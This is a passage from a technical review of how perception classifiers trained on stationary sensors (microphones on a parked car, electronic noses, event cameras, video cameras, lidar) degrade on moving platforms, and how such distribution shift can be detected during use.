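The false alarms also differ from those of Mattar's parked networks, which labelled practically every driving clip "vehicle". A warning that never stopped would count as one false alarm per recording, or about 360 an hour for ten-second recordings. A rate of 1,660 an hour means the warning started four or five times per recording, assuming Xu and Sankar counted alarms the same way in both conditions. Reflections that change direction would make the warning start and stop repeatedly, but so would noise that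 makes the scores fluctuate around the threshold.

#### Was it a transfer test?

Xu and Sankar describe the released classifier only as one trained without the test recordings. To reproduce the results for the parked car, the Delft group's instructions use a file called "timeHorizonStaticClassifierExcludedTestset", where "static" means parked. The instructions mention no classifier trained on drives, so the drop from 0.70 to 0.56 is probably a transfer result. This is not certain from the paper or the instructions, because the instructions also give a similar file name without "static", and Schulz and colleagues trained a driving classifier for their own paper.

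There is also no moving-data baseline on the same measures, so the share of the drop due to the shift is unknown.

#### Ego-noise or position?

Xu and Sankar conclude that ego-noise is what limits the system on a moving car. Their design can't separate the effect of noise from that of the change in position, because both occur in every drive. To test noise alone, they could have added sound recorded on empty drives to the parked recordings.

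The Delft group's driving score of 0.76 is evidence that noise is not the whole explanation. A classifier trained on driving clips, which contain the same kind of ego-noise, recognised many of the vehicles when tested near the familiar position. Noise may still have caused many of the released classifier's errors if it was trained only on parked clips.

The group recorded three junctions with a parked car in December 2019 and from a driving car in August 2020, so the weather and background noise may have changed along with the car's motion. At the other two, Kwekerij and Vermeerstraat, it made both sets of recordings on a single day in January 2020. Kwekerij gave Mattar's best transfer score, but the score at Vermeerstraat was no better than chance, so recording on the same day did not prevent failure.

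### New junctions without any change in motion

A location hold-out excludes one junction from training and tests only on that junction. Mattar did this separately for parked and driving clips. In the table below, "trained elsewhere" means trained at the other enclosed junction for the first two rows, and at the other two of the more open junctions for the rest. All values are balanced accuracies, and the last column is for training on parked clips and testing on driving clips from the same junction.

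| Junction tested | Parked clips, trained here | Parked clips, trained elsewhere | Driving clips, trained here | Driving clips, trained elsewhere | Driving clips, trained on parked clips from here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Boogerd (enclosed) | 0.900 | 0.747 | 0.658 | 0.643 | 0.516 |
| Kwekerij (enclosed) | 0.866 | 0.629 | 0.638 | 0.621 | 0.620 |
| Willem Dreeslaan | 0.912 | 0.871 | 0.548 | 0.509 | 0.500 |
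| Vermeerstraat | 0.808 | 0.818 | 0.517 | 0.557 | 0.496 |
| Geerboogerd | 0.765 | 0.744 | 0.523 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

With the car parked, testing at a location absent from the training data lowered the score by 0.15 and 0.24 at the enclosed junctions, but by no more than 0.04 at the others. The networks tested at the enclosed junctions had trained on 90 or 131 clips from one other location, while the rest had trained on about 250 to 290 clips from two locations. The number of training locations, the number of clips or the type of street could each explain the difference.

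The failure at Kwekerij resembles the failure when the car is moving. Networks trained on parked clips from Anna Boogerd recognised every vehicle in the parked clips from Kwekerij, but gave false alarms for 74% of the empty ones. Neither set of clips includes the noise of a moving Prius, so a network can label most empty clips "vehicle" without mistaking ego-noise for a car.

At Anna Boogerd, whether the training clips were recorded while driving mattered more than where they were recorded. Networks trained on 43 driving clips from Kwekerij scored 0.643 on Anna Boogerd's driving clips, while networks trained on 90 parked clips from Anna Boogerd scored 0.516. At Kwekerij, the two kinds of training worked equally well. The three more open junctions can't be used for this comparison, because even networks trained on driving clips from those junctions scored close to chance.

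Mattar also trained networks on driving clips from the more open junctions and tested them at the enclosed ones. These networks scored 0.559, while networks trained on parked clips from the enclosed junctions scored 0.539. The baseline was 0.756. In this case, a change in the type of street was about as harmful as a change in motion, although the more open junctions were already poor training material.

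Schulz and colleagues repeated the same exchange between street types with the array. The third column below gives their accuracy with four labels, and the fourth gives it converted, as before, to balanced accuracy with two labels.

| Trained on | Tested on | Array, four labels | Array, two labels | One microphone (Mattar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked, more open | Parked, enclosed | 0.66 | 0.81–0.83 | 0.826 |
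| Parked, enclosed | Parked, more open | 0.79 | 0.83–0.90 | 0.760 |
| Driving, more open | Driving, enclosed | 0.53 | at most 0.58 | 0.559 |
| Driving, enclosed | Driving, more open | 0.56 | 0.72–0.73 | 0.593 |

On driving clips, the array's four-label accuracy with training on the same type of street was 0.84 at the enclosed junctions and 0.75 at the more open ones. Training on a different type of street lowered these accuracies by 0.31 and 0.19 respectively. Both drops are larger than the 0.16 gap between the separate parked and driving scores, although that gap measures the difference in difficulty between parked and driving clips, not how well training on one transfers to the other.

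The result of 0.66 in the top row is worse than it looks, because the classifier gave almost none of the hidden vehicles the correct label (the Jaccard index was 0.03 for both left and right). The published figures imply that it labelled about 40 of the 71 hidden cars "no vehicle" and about 30 "in view". With only two labels, those 30 count as detected, which is why the array then does as well as the single microphone. But the array no longer showed that a car was hidden and on which side, which is its main advantage.

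In Xu and Sankar's hold-out tests, all with a parked car, the warning threshold worked at new junctions, but the learned reflection patterns often did not. When they excluded a junction only from the calibration of the threshold, the system detected 86% of the hidden vehicles at 97 false alarms an hour, much the same as before. When they also retrained the classifier without that junction, detection fell to 76% and false alarms rose to 282 an hour. The retrained classifiers detected every vehicle at two junctions, eight of eight and eleven of eleven, but only one of six at another.

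The calibrated rule detected only 29% of vehicles on the drives, so by this measure they were harder than a new junction. The comparison is uneven because the drives may have been harder for any classifier.

A classifier trained on stationary microphones can also fail at other sites for reasons unrelated to walls. Xu and Sankar trained a simple classifier on the strength of roadside sound in 16 frequency bands. It separated passing vehicles from background noise with an AUROC of 0.999, mostly by loudness. Without loudness, the AUROC fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, and neither version was useful on phone recordings from other sites.

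### Why location matters for a test of motion

If researchers train a classifier on clips from a parked car at one junction and test it on clips from a moving car at another, they need at least two more tests to interpret a low score, one with a parked car at the second junction and one with a moving car at the first.

Given the hold-out results, the parked score of 0.92 should be read as accuracy at familiar junctions, because cross-validation puts clips from all five junctions into both training and testing. A car in ordinary use will mostly be at unfamiliar ones. More drives at the same five junctions would add ego-noise and new positions to the training data, but not recordings made near different walls.

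Mattar suspected that the networks had partly learned the background noise of each place instead of the sound of vehicles. The noise could help predict a label if the two happened to coincide, for instance if a building site was active mainly during the empty recordings. Such a cue would raise the cross-validation score but be useless or misleading at another junction.

A simpler classifier may be less prone to this. Schulz (2021), in *Acoustic Non-Line-of-Sight Vehicle Localization in Urban Environments*, compared two trained methods at the five junctions. The one with fewer parameters did better on most tasks, including tests in a different environment.

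The walls are the larger difficulty for the array. *Fusing Bird’s Eye View Map Encoding With Simulated Sounds*, a later Delft thesis, describes the existing model as limited to a specific set of T-junctions because the local geometry changes the sound. With the right settings, simulated sound could be realistic for a given junction, but the thesis found no single group of settings that worked for every junction.

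## Experiments with gas sensors, event cameras, video cameras and lidar

When the Prius drove off, its noise and position changed together, so the Delft recordings can't show how much harm each did. An indoor robot allows more control because it can travel down the same corridor hundreds of times at different speeds. In *Gas Classification in Motion*, Monroy and Gonzalez-Jimenez (2017) tested an electronic nose this way. Their robot made more than 240 inspections of a long corridor containing a source of ethanol and one of acetone, and a classifier had to tell the gases apart.

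### An electronic nose on a still and a moving robot

*Olfaction, Vision, and Semantics for Mobile Robots* describes the set-up of these runs. The robot drove at about 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 m/s, and its electronic nose had ten metal-oxide sensors that gave five readings a second. For the transfer test, the researchers trained the classifiers on samples collected while both the robot and the gas source stood still, then tested them on the runs at each of the four speeds.

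The experiment used two common types of classifier. Naive Bayes treats each input as separate evidence and multiplies the probabilities. A support vector machine finds the widest gap between the classes, and the version used here can draw curved boundaries. Accuracy fell noticeably as the robot went faster, and in the worst configurations motion lowered it by up to 30%.

The largest loss of accuracy, 30%, could mean a fall from, for example, 90% to 60% if it is measured in percentage points, or from 90% to 63% if it is a share of the original accuracy. If the classifier chooses between only two gases, guessing is right half the time, so either fall would remove most of its advantage over guessing. The average loss must be smaller than 30%.

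In the same experiment, classifiers trained on samples collected in motion were more accurate on average than those trained on still samples, and their accuracy did not fall as speed increased. The readings from a moving robot therefore still contained enough information to tell ethanol from acetone, and much of the loss in accuracy came from training on still samples. At the more open Delft junctions, by contrast, Mattar's network did little better than chance even with driving clips in its training data.

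The training data didn't have to be collected at the same speed as the test data. *Towards Odor-Sensitive Mobile Robots* (Monroy and Gonzalez-Jimenez, 2018) concludes that training on samples from a few different speeds within the robot's range should be enough.

The simple model of a slow sensor suggests why. The table extends the earlier example, in which the plume is one metre wide and a classifier uses the ratio of a faster sensor's reading (time constant 5 seconds) to a slower one's (20 seconds).

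| Robot | Time in the gas | Ratio of the two readings |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still for several minutes | Long | 1.0 |
| 0.2 m/s | 5 s | 2.9 |
| 0.4 m/s | 2.5 s | 3.3 |
| 0.6 m/s | 1.7 s | 3.5 |

Going from a standstill to the lowest speed changes the ratio by 1.9, while tripling the speed after that adds only about 0.7. The ratio can't exceed 20 ÷ 5 = 4 at any speed. In this model, all moving samples resemble one another more than they resemble a long still exposure. A classifier trained at 0.2 m/s would therefore need to extrapolate much less than one trained at a standstill.

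The model also suggests that the still condition is difficult mainly because the gas exposure is long and steady. A still robot can record short exposures if somebody moves the gas instead. In one test of their multi-chamber nose, Gonzalez-Jimenez and colleagues kept the robot still and held a cup of acetone to the air inlet three times, for a few seconds each time. Samples like these might transfer better to a moving robot, although they would lack the air currents that the robot itself causes.

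In a second test, the group placed three cups of acetone two metres apart in a corridor and drove the robot past them at 0.2 m/s. The robot reached a new cup every ten seconds, but a sensor exposed to acetone takes about 35 seconds to recover, so the readings from a conventional nose did not show three separate sources. If one of the cups had held ethanol, its signal would have overlapped with the remaining acetone signal, and a classifier would have had to identify a mixture of old and new gas.

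### What else changes when the robot moves

The still and moving samples used the same corridor and gases, but they differed in more than speed. A robot stirs the air as it drives, which changes how the gas reaches the sensors. A faster sensor would not remove this chemical equivalent of ego-noise, which is part of any realistic test of motion.

Labelling is a harder problem because gas spreads through a room in irregular patches, so nobody knows exactly which gas is at the sensor at a given moment. Monroy and Gonzalez-Jimenez describe this lack of ground truth as a major obstacle, and they note that researchers usually have to work in semi-controlled settings where they can make a reasonable assumption about it. Labels based on the robot's position are less reliable when the robot is moving. A sensor that lags by ten seconds still responds to gas from two metres back at 0.2 m/s and six metres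 back at 0.6 m/s, so some of the apparent errors at high speed could be readings of gas the robot had just left.

Trincavelli and colleagues found that a robot's movement strategy also affected the properties of the signals from its electronic nose; Monroy and Gonzalez-Jimenez review these earlier experiments. A speed test along a single corridor therefore provides little evidence about a robot that turns, stops or circles a source.

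Another way to isolate the effect of gas speed is to keep the nose still and change the wind. Vergara and colleagues placed nine electronic noses in a wind tunnel and varied the wind speed, the gas and the positions of the noses. The wind speed used in training affected accuracy, and they recommended training under all the conditions expected in use. Monroy and Gonzalez-Jimenez treat this as a counterpart to their own result. The analogy is imperfect because wind also dilutes and spreads a plume, while a faster robot only spends less time in it.

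*Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* (2021) reports that the wind-tunnel experimenters recorded the gases in batches, one gas after another, while the sensors' resting signal slowly drifted. The signal before any gas arrived was often enough to predict which gas would come next. Subtracting this starting value did not fully solve the problem, and accuracy was substantially lower on a subset with little drift. The wind-tunnel accuracies are therefore probably too high, and the effect of wind speed on them is hard to interpret.

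The same fault could be mistaken for an effect of motion. Suppose an engineer uses stationary sensors to record all the ethanol samples in the morning and all the acetone samples in the afternoon. The classifier may learn the difference between the sensors' morning and afternoon signals instead of the difference between the gases. If the moving runs alternate between the two gases, the time of day no longer indicates the gas, and accuracy falls even though the robot's speed isn't the cause. Alternating the gases in the stationary recordings as well would prevent the mistake.

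A test on another robot shows that a classifier trained on data collected in motion can still work several weeks later. In *Application of an Array of Metal-Oxide Semiconductor Gas Sensors*, Palacín, Martínez and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier for air, ethanol and acetone on 11 trips along a university corridor in early May 2018, at 0.13 to 0.16 m/s. The robot repeated the route in late June. With a single gas source in its earlier position, the classifier's output changed from air to the correct gas as the robot approached.

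The sensor moved along the same path in training and testing, so the experiment tested the passage of time more than a change in motion. Palacín and colleagues also used a generous criterion, counting an identification as correct even when the classifier displayed both gases during a trip, as long as it displayed the right one for longer. They had no classifier trained at a standstill, so their result shows only that a small set of moving samples can be useful.

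### Event cameras and a change in the direction of motion

Researchers using event cameras can vary the motion and keep almost everything else fixed, because they can show the camera the same picture repeatedly. Zhu and colleagues, who devised the method of dividing event positions by time, used handwritten digits. The N-MNIST data set contains recordings of the digits on a screen, made with a real event camera that moved in three set ways for each digit. A network that learns a digit from one movement should ideally recognise it from the other two.

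A network trained on three motions recognised 99.1% of new digits shown with those motions. The same type of network trained on only one motion recognised 43.7%.

The test set for the 43.7% includes the motion that the network had learned, so the average hides an even larger failure. If the three motions were equally common and the network still recognised about 99% of digits with the familiar one, its accuracy on the other two was

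(3 × 0.437 − 0.99) ÷ 2 = 0.16

There are ten digits, so guessing gives 0.10. With the two new motions, the network had lost almost all of its skill.

A further test rules out unfamiliar handwriting as the cause. The researchers showed the network all three motions of each digit in the training set, and it scored 44.2%, hardly more than on new digits. The network had already learned these digits, but it could not recognise most of them when the camera moved differently.

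Training on three motions also used more recordings than training on one, so the comparison is not perfectly even. However, every network trained for 60,000 steps, and the digits were the same. Having fewer recordings might slightly lower the score on the motion used in training, but it would not explain a fall almost to chance on the others.

Wang (2019), in *Motion Equivariance of Event-Based Camera Data with the Temporal Normalization Transform*, uses the digit 1 to show how the direction of camera motion changes the data. Reversing a diagonal camera motion swaps the positive and negative events and makes the cloud of events lean the other way in space and time. A person looking at the accumulated events may still see a 1, but the network receives different numbers.

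The camera moved in both training and testing, so the experiment tested transfer from one motion to several, not from a still camera to a moving one. A still-to-moving test is hardly possible with these digits because a still event camera in steady light records almost nothing from a motionless picture. A still camera does record events from an object that moves by itself, such as a pedestrian, and the experiment suggests that the variety of directions in those recordings matters. A camera beside a one-way street, for example, would record movement in few directions.

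### Temporal normalization, step by step

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, the temporal normalization transform, turns a change in velocity into a sideways shift. Suppose a point starts 8 pixels to the right of the centre and crosses the image at a constant velocity. The table shows two recordings, one with the point moving at +2 pixels per unit of time and the other at −1.

| Time | Position at +2 | Position ÷ time | Position at −1 | Position ÷ time | Difference after dividing |
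|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Before the division, the gap between the two sets of positions grows over time from 3 to 12 pixels. Afterwards it stays at 3, the difference between the velocities. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so shifting its input only shifts the features.

The complete method has four steps:

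1. A small network produces a heat map over the image, and the centre of this map serves as a landmark on the object. The program subtracts the landmark's position from that of every event.
2. The program divides each position by the time of the event.
3. It sorts the events into a three-dimensional grid with nine time bins. An event that falls between two bins contributes to both, in proportion to how close it is to each.
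4. A second network with two convolutional layers, followed by two fully connected ones, classifies the grid.

The first step, subtracting the position of a landmark on the digit, removes differences in the digit's location before the division by time. Without this step, the division would disrupt the network's usual tolerance for objects in different places. If a digit sits 6 pixels further to the right, dividing by time turns this into a shift of 6 pixels at time 1 but only 1 pixel at time 6, which distorts the pattern instead of shifting it. The landmark can be any point, provided it is the same one on every example of a class.

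The researchers compared an ordinary network with two versions of the transform, one using a learned landmark and the other using the centre of the image as a fixed landmark. They also simulated a data set called N-MOVING-MNIST, in which a virtual camera passes each digit in 30 directions, 12 degrees apart. All values are shares of digits recognised.

| Training | Test | Ordinary network | Transform, image centre | Transform, learned landmark |
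|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three motions | The same three | 0.991 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| One motion | Three, new digits | 0.437 | 0.468 | 0.485 |
| One motion | Three, training digits | 0.442 | 0.464 | 0.481 |
| Three motions | 30 simulated motions | 0.396 | 0.592 | 0.566 |
| One motion | 30 simulated motions | 0.207 | 0.318 | 0.324 |

The transform lowers accuracy by one percentage point when training already covers every motion, and raises it when training doesn't. The largest gain is almost 20 points, for networks trained on three real motions and tested on 30 simulated ones. But this test also replaced the real camera with a simulated one, so the new directions are not the only cause of the drop from 0.991 to 0.396.

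With one training motion, the transform with a learned landmark raises accuracy on the two unfamiliar motions only modestly, from about 0.16 to 0.24 by the earlier calculation. Training on more varied data helped far more than building the geometry into the network.

The division doesn't undo the reversal of polarity or restore the missing edges parallel to the motion, so the network may still receive different parts of the same digit. The convolutional layers also pass the shift on to the fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for each position and no built-in tolerance for shifts, so these layers may still have to learn the effects of different velocities.

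The division also causes problems at both ends of a recording. As time approaches zero, the result grows without limit, so the program has to discard events that land outside the grid. The researchers scaled time to run from 0 to 8 so that events could land outside the grid only in the first bin. At time 8, an event 40 pixels from the landmark moves to 5 pixels from it, and details that were several pixels apart may fall into the same cell.

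For a vehicle, the method's most serious limit is its assumption that velocity is constant across the object. When a camera moves forwards, the image expands, and points further from the centre of the expansion move faster. Wang argues that the velocity is nearly constant over a short enough time, but notes that this fails over longer periods and for objects that change shape, such as a walking person. Zhu and colleagues left out N-CARS, a set of real driving recordings, because many of its scenes break the assumption, so the method's success with digits is not evidence that it works on a road.

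### A video network trained mostly with still cameras

Ordinary video cameras do record motionless scenes, so they allow a test closer to the still-to-moving case. *Deep Learning for Robust Motion Segmentation with Non-Static Cameras* (Bosch, 2020) presents MOSNET, a network that takes five consecutive frames and classifies each pixel of the middle frame as part of a moving object or the background.

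If the camera is still, a pixel that changes from frame to frame probably belongs to something that moves. If the camera turns, pixels at the edges of buildings and kerbs change too. The same change in a small patch of the image may therefore be labelled "moving" in the training data but be "static" in deployment, which is a shift in the distribution of labels given the input.

Bosch trained MOSNET on CDNet2014, a collection of 53 videos in 11 categories, and held out one video from each category for testing. This left 79,818 frames for development, a fifth of which were used to monitor training. The videos come mainly from still cameras. Shaking cameras account for 1,420 of the development frames (1.8%), and cameras that pan, tilt or zoom also account for only a small part.

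The score is the F-measure, another name for F1. It combines precision, the share of pixels labelled "moving" that really are, with recall, the share of truly moving pixels that the network finds:

F-measure = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On the held-out videos, MOSNET averaged 0.803. It scored 0.941 on simple scenes and 0.688 with a shaking camera. It scored 0.898 in the panning, tilting and zooming category, but the camera in the test video stood still most of the time and made only quick pans. The score is therefore limited evidence of how MOSNET would perform on a vehicle, where the camera moves almost continuously.

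Bosch therefore tested the network on a different collection, LASIESTA, in which 9,850 of the 18,425 frames come from scenes with a moving camera. MOSNET was not retrained, and its F-measure fell to 0.429 across the collection. Its precision was 0.284, so 72% of the pixels it labelled "moving" were static. These two figures imply a recall of about 0.88, so MOSNET's errors were mostly false alarms rather than missed objects, as with Mattar's networks in the moving Prius.

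#### Aligning the frames first

To reduce the effect of camera motion, Bosch added a step before the network. A program finds up to 5,000 distinctive points in each frame, such as corners, and matches them with points in the middle frame. It uses the best 10% of the matches to calculate a single transformation that aligns the matched points, then applies it to the whole frame. In one example, the camera turned right between two frames, and the program shifted one of them about 70 pixels sideways and 2 pixels vertically to fit the other.

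| Test set | Precision | F-measure |
|---|---|---|
| LASIESTA, original frames | 0.284 | 0.429 |
| LASIESTA, aligned frames | 0.564 | 0.685 |
| CDNet2014, original frames | – | 0.803 |
| CDNet2014, aligned frames | – | 0.715 |

On LASIESTA, alignment almost doubled precision and left recall nearly unchanged. The benefit grew with camera movement and was greatest in an outdoor scene with the strongest simulated shaking, where the F-measure rose about tenfold. Since an F-measure can't exceed 1, the network must have scored roughly 0.1 or less there without alignment.

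On CDNet2014, alignment made the results worse. The F-measure fell by 42% (from 0.665 to about 0.39) in the video with air turbulence and by 21% (from 0.926 to about 0.73) in the one with a moving background. Waves or shimmering hot air filled much of the image in these videos, and their distinctive points moved together. The program treated this movement as camera motion and shifted frames that were already aligned. Measuring the camera's rotation with a gyroscope could prevent this error.

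A single transformation can align the whole frame when a camera only rotates, because the shift in the image doesn't depend on how far away objects are. When the camera moves sideways, parallax makes near objects shift further than distant ones. With a focal length of 300 pixels and a sideways movement of 10 cm between frames, a lamp post 5 m away shifts by 6 pixels and a wall 30 m away by 1 pixel. Aligning the wall leaves the lamp post 5 pixels out of place, so the lamp post still seems to move.

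LASIESTA's moving-camera scenes include panning, tilting and shaking. Frames recorded during these motions are easier to align than frames from a camera driving past lamp posts. Of the 9,850 frames, 8,700 belong to categories with simulated motion. If software simulated that motion by shifting ordinary frames, near and distant objects moved by the same amount, which made alignment even easier.

#### Camera motion or a new collection of videos?

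The fall from 0.803 to 0.429 can't be due to camera motion alone, because the places and objects changed too. In LASIESTA, MOSNET often labelled static red objects as moving, and in one scene a conspicuous backpack. Bosch partly blames the training labels. CDNet2014 labels some objects as moving although they stand still for part of the video, which may have taught the network to pick out conspicuous things.

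The gain from alignment is better evidence for an effect of motion. Alignment changes only where objects appear in the frames, not the objects or the network, so most of the increase of 0.256 probably comes from undoing camera movement. The remaining gap can't be attributed to a single cause, because alignment is incomplete and the two collections differ in difficulty. Bosch did not train a network on LASIESTA's moving-camera scenes, so there is no baseline trained on moving data.

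A change of scene can be as damaging as this change of collection. Bosch discusses FgSegNet_v2, a network that scores 0.985 on CDNet2014 when its training includes other frames from the same videos. When other researchers retrained it and tested it on unseen videos, it scored 0.372. The original network could learn the background of each video, much as a classifier can learn the walls of a junction in Delft. In Bosch's test on an unseen driveway, it labelled two parked cars as moving, so it seems to have learned what vehicles look like instead of how to recognise motion.

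Three other methods tested on unseen videos provide weaker evidence about motion. Of the 11 categories, all three scored lowest in the one with panning, tilting and zooming cameras (0.628, 0.455 and 0.428). These scores can't be compared directly with MOSNET's 0.898 because the researchers chose different test videos.

### Lidar on roadsides, cars and bicycles

A lidar sends out laser pulses and measures how long the reflections take to return. This produces a three-dimensional cloud of points, in which a detector marks each road user with a box and a label. Lidars on roadside poles are stationary and those on cars move, but several other things also differ between the two setups, so transferring a detector from one to the other doesn't test the effect of motion alone.

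One difference is the lidar's height. A lidar on a 5 m pole records the roofs of cars and can detect cars behind the nearest one, whereas a lidar on a car records mostly the sides of other cars, and the nearest car hides those behind it.

The number of lidar beams also matters. A pedestrian 1.7 m tall fills about 5 degrees of the vertical field of view at 20 m. If 32 beams cover 40 degrees, about four hit the pedestrian, compared with about 15 if there are 128 beams. A detector trained on dense outlines may not recognise sparse ones, even if neither lidar moves.

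Finally, a lidar on a pole always has the same background, so an engineer can record the empty street once and delete every point that matches it. A detector trained on the remaining points never has to learn to distinguish pedestrians from signposts. On a car, this deletion no longer works, so the detector would also receive points from signposts and could mistake them for pedestrians. Motion would cause these errors indirectly, by disrupting a processing step that requires a still sensor.

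To measure the effect of motion itself, researchers would need to use the same lidar on the same car, parked and driving. Even then, the shapes in the scans would change slightly because the car moves during each scan. At 15 km/h, it moves about 40 cm if one rotation of the lidar takes a tenth of a second.

#### From cars to a bicycle

*Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection* (2026) shows how much accuracy a detector can lose even when the training and deployment sensors both move. Finkbeiner, Buettner and colleagues took four detectors trained on nuScenes, a large set of recordings from cars, and tested them on three held-out scenes of lidar data from a bicycle in Munich. They then trained the detectors further on 941 frames from the bicycle and tested them again on the same scenes.

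The training frames cover about eight minutes of riding. The researchers labelled them automatically by combining the outputs of several car-trained detectors and linking the detections from frame to frame. People checked and corrected only the labels of the 86 test frames.

Scores are percentages of average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. Each cell gives the score before and after the further training.

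| Detector | Vehicles | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 68.5 → 81.3 | 27.9 → 59.7 | 48.9 → 74.4 | 48.4 → 71.8 |
| SECOND-MH | 78.6 → 80.7 | 44.1 → 68.3 | 47.0 → 73.5 | 56.6 → 74.2 |
| TransFusion-L | 78.8 → 83.8 | 49.7 → 69.8 | 58.4 → 77.7 | 62.3 → 77.1 |
| VoxelNeXt | 79.3 → 83.5 | 51.8 → 70.5 | 59.5 → 77.7 | 63.5 → 77.2 |

The scores after further training serve as a baseline for the bicycle. The car-trained detectors scored between 14 and 23 points below this baseline on average. Three of the four lost 5 points or fewer on vehicles, but all four lost at least 18 on pedestrians and cyclists.

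Finkbeiner and colleagues attribute part of this to the lidar's low position on the bicycle. From there, poles, plants and street furniture look more like standing people than they do from the roof of a car, and some of the original detectors produced many false pedestrians. The training data also differed, with cyclists making up less than 1% of the labels in nuScenes but 13% of those in the bicycle training set.

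The car and the bicycle both move, so the loss comes from the lower viewpoint, the different lidars, the different streets and the mix of road users. A bicycle also leans and swerves more than a car, and the experiment doesn't separate this from the other differences. If such changes alone can lower a detector's score by 14 to 23 points, a similar loss between a roadside lidar and a car would not be evidence that motion had an effect.

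The size of the loss is less certain than its direction. All the scores come from three 15-second test scenes, a total of 45 seconds of riding. The people who checked the test frames also started from automatic labels made by the same process as the training labels, so any small biases they left uncorrected would favour the detectors trained on that process's output. However, all four retrained detectors scored higher than the automatic labels themselves, which reached a mean of 63.9, so the detectors did more than copy the labels.

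### Comparison of the experiments

The electronic nose experiment was the only one in which a classifier was trained purely on data from a stationary sensor and tested on a moving one. The table lists the direction of each transfer and the other differences that could have affected the result.

| Study | Sensor | Training condition | Test condition | Result | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
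| Monroy and Gonzalez-Jimenez | Electronic nose | Robot and gas source still | Same type of robot run at 0.2–0.6 m/s | Accuracy fell with speed, by up to 30%; training in motion did better on average | Stirred air, uncertain labels |
| Palacín and colleagues | Electronic nose | Robot at 0.13–0.16 m/s | Same route weeks later | Correct gas named near a single source | Ageing of the sensors; no still training |
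| Zhu and colleagues | Event camera | One camera motion | Three motions, including the one in training | 0.437, against 0.991 after training on all three | Fewer training recordings |
| Zhu and colleagues | Event camera | Three real motions | 30 simulated motions | 0.396, or up to 0.592 with the transform | Simulated instead of real camera |
| Bosch | Video camera | Mostly still cameras | Still and moving cameras in another collection | F-measure 0.429, or 0.685 with aligned frames | Places, objects and labels; no moving-data baseline |
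| Finkbeiner and colleagues | Lidar | Moving cars | Moving bicycle | Mean precision 48–64%, against 72–77% after further training | Height, lidar type, streets, mix of road users |

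## Detecting the shift during use

Researchers can count errors in experiments like these because the test data is labeled. A classifier in use has no such labels, so its operator needs another way to tell when conditions have changed. One option is a monitor, a program that runs alongside the classifier and raises an alarm when it detects a change.

### Speed and vibration

For a classifier trained in a parked car, the simplest monitor is the speedometer. Any speed above zero is outside the training range, so the alarm goes off as soon as the car moves, before the classifier has processed any clips recorded while driving. For a classifier trained on a robot moving at 0.2 to 0.6 m/s, like Monroy and Gonzalez-Jimenez's, the alarm would go off at any speed outside that range, including when the robot stops.

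An inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation, detects some changes that a speedometer doesn't, such as a robot turning its head while its wheels stand still. It may also pick up the vibration of an idling engine. It can't replace the speedometer, because it measures little acceleration when a car drives at constant speed on a smooth road.

Neither instrument responds to wind or to a new place. Mattar's networks raised false alarms for 74% of the empty clips from an unfamiliar junction, but the car was parked throughout, so a speedometer would have given no warning.

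A speed alarm can also give false warnings, because it goes off even when the classifier works well in motion. At Kwekerij, Mattar's networks trained on parked clips did almost as well on driving clips as networks trained on driving clips. An engineer can raise the monitor's speed threshold in such cases, but only after measuring accuracy at several speeds, which requires labelled data recorded in motion.

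### Counting the outputs

A program can detect, without labels, when a network gives the same answer to almost every clip, as Mattar's did in the moving Prius. In Mattar's parked data, 68% of the clips contained a vehicle. If a classifier normally outputs "vehicle" at this rate, the chance of ten such outputs in a row from independent clips is 0.68¹⁰, or about 2%, and the chance of thirty in a row is about 1 in 100,000.

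Ten in a row is weak evidence of a shift during long use, because about seven runs of ten or more would occur by chance among 1,000 independent clips. Runs of thirty would almost never occur by chance, but the car would have to collect thirty independent clips before it could raise an alarm.

The monitor is also slowest to detect the most likely kind of failure, a lean towards the label that was more common in training. Van Laar's and Mattar's parked-car classifiers both failed this way, and long runs of a common label are fairly likely by chance. In van Laar's parked-car data, 79% of clips had no vehicle, so ten "no vehicle" outputs in a row have a 9% chance, while four outputs in a row of a label with a 32% share have only a 1% chance.

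These calculations fail for overlapping windows. Mattar's one-second windows started 0.1 seconds apart, so thirty in a row covered only 3.9 seconds of sound. A single car audible for four seconds can therefore produce thirty "vehicle" outputs, which together are no more surprising than encountering one car. Leaving gaps between the windows helps only partly, because rain or roadworks can affect a whole drive. Using one clip per junction, taken from several drives, makes the clips closer to independent, but requires as many junctions as clips.

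In a classifier's outputs, a real change in traffic looks the same as a failure. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) uses these outputs to detect changes in how common each class is, since such changes alter the mix of outputs. For an engineer trying to detect the effect of motion, the same changes cause needless alarms. If the car enters a district where 95% of the crossing streets have traffic, even a perfect classifier has a 60% chance of outputting "vehicle" ten times in a row. The Delft group also staged many of its recordings, so the reference rate should come from normal use rather than from their 68%, which is not realistic for ordinary driving.

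Some failures don't produce long runs of the same output. In Xu and Sankar's test on the Delft drives, a new warning started about every two seconds.

### Comparing recent inputs with training inputs

Another type of monitor ignores the outputs and compares the inputs themselves. A two-sample test estimates whether two sets of examples could come from the same distribution. Jang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential Covariate Shift Detection Using Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, build on a version that uses a second classifier, like the one for calculating importance weights:

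1. A program takes equal numbers of training clips and recent clips and labels them "old" and "new".
2. It trains the second classifier on half of these clips to distinguish old from new.
3. It counts the correct answers on the other half.
4. If both sets come from the same distribution, the second classifier can only guess. With 100 test clips, guessing gives 64 or more correct answers with a probability of about 0.3%, so a count this high is good evidence of a shift.

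In a car, clips arrive one after another, and training a new classifier after each one would take too long. Jang and colleagues instead update the same second classifier continually. At each step, the program pairs a new clip with a random training clip, and the second classifier predicts which source each came from. The program then calculates a confidence interval for the accuracy of recent predictions and raises an alarm if the interval excludes 0.5. It trains the second classifier on the new pair only after this check. Testing on each pair before training on it keeps the test fair without setting any data aside.

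The group tested the method on 1,000 pictures of dogs, switching between 60 familiar breeds and 60 new ones every 250 pictures. After the first switch, the method needed 190 pictures to reach a detection rate of 80%. A version that set aside every second example for testing needed 720.

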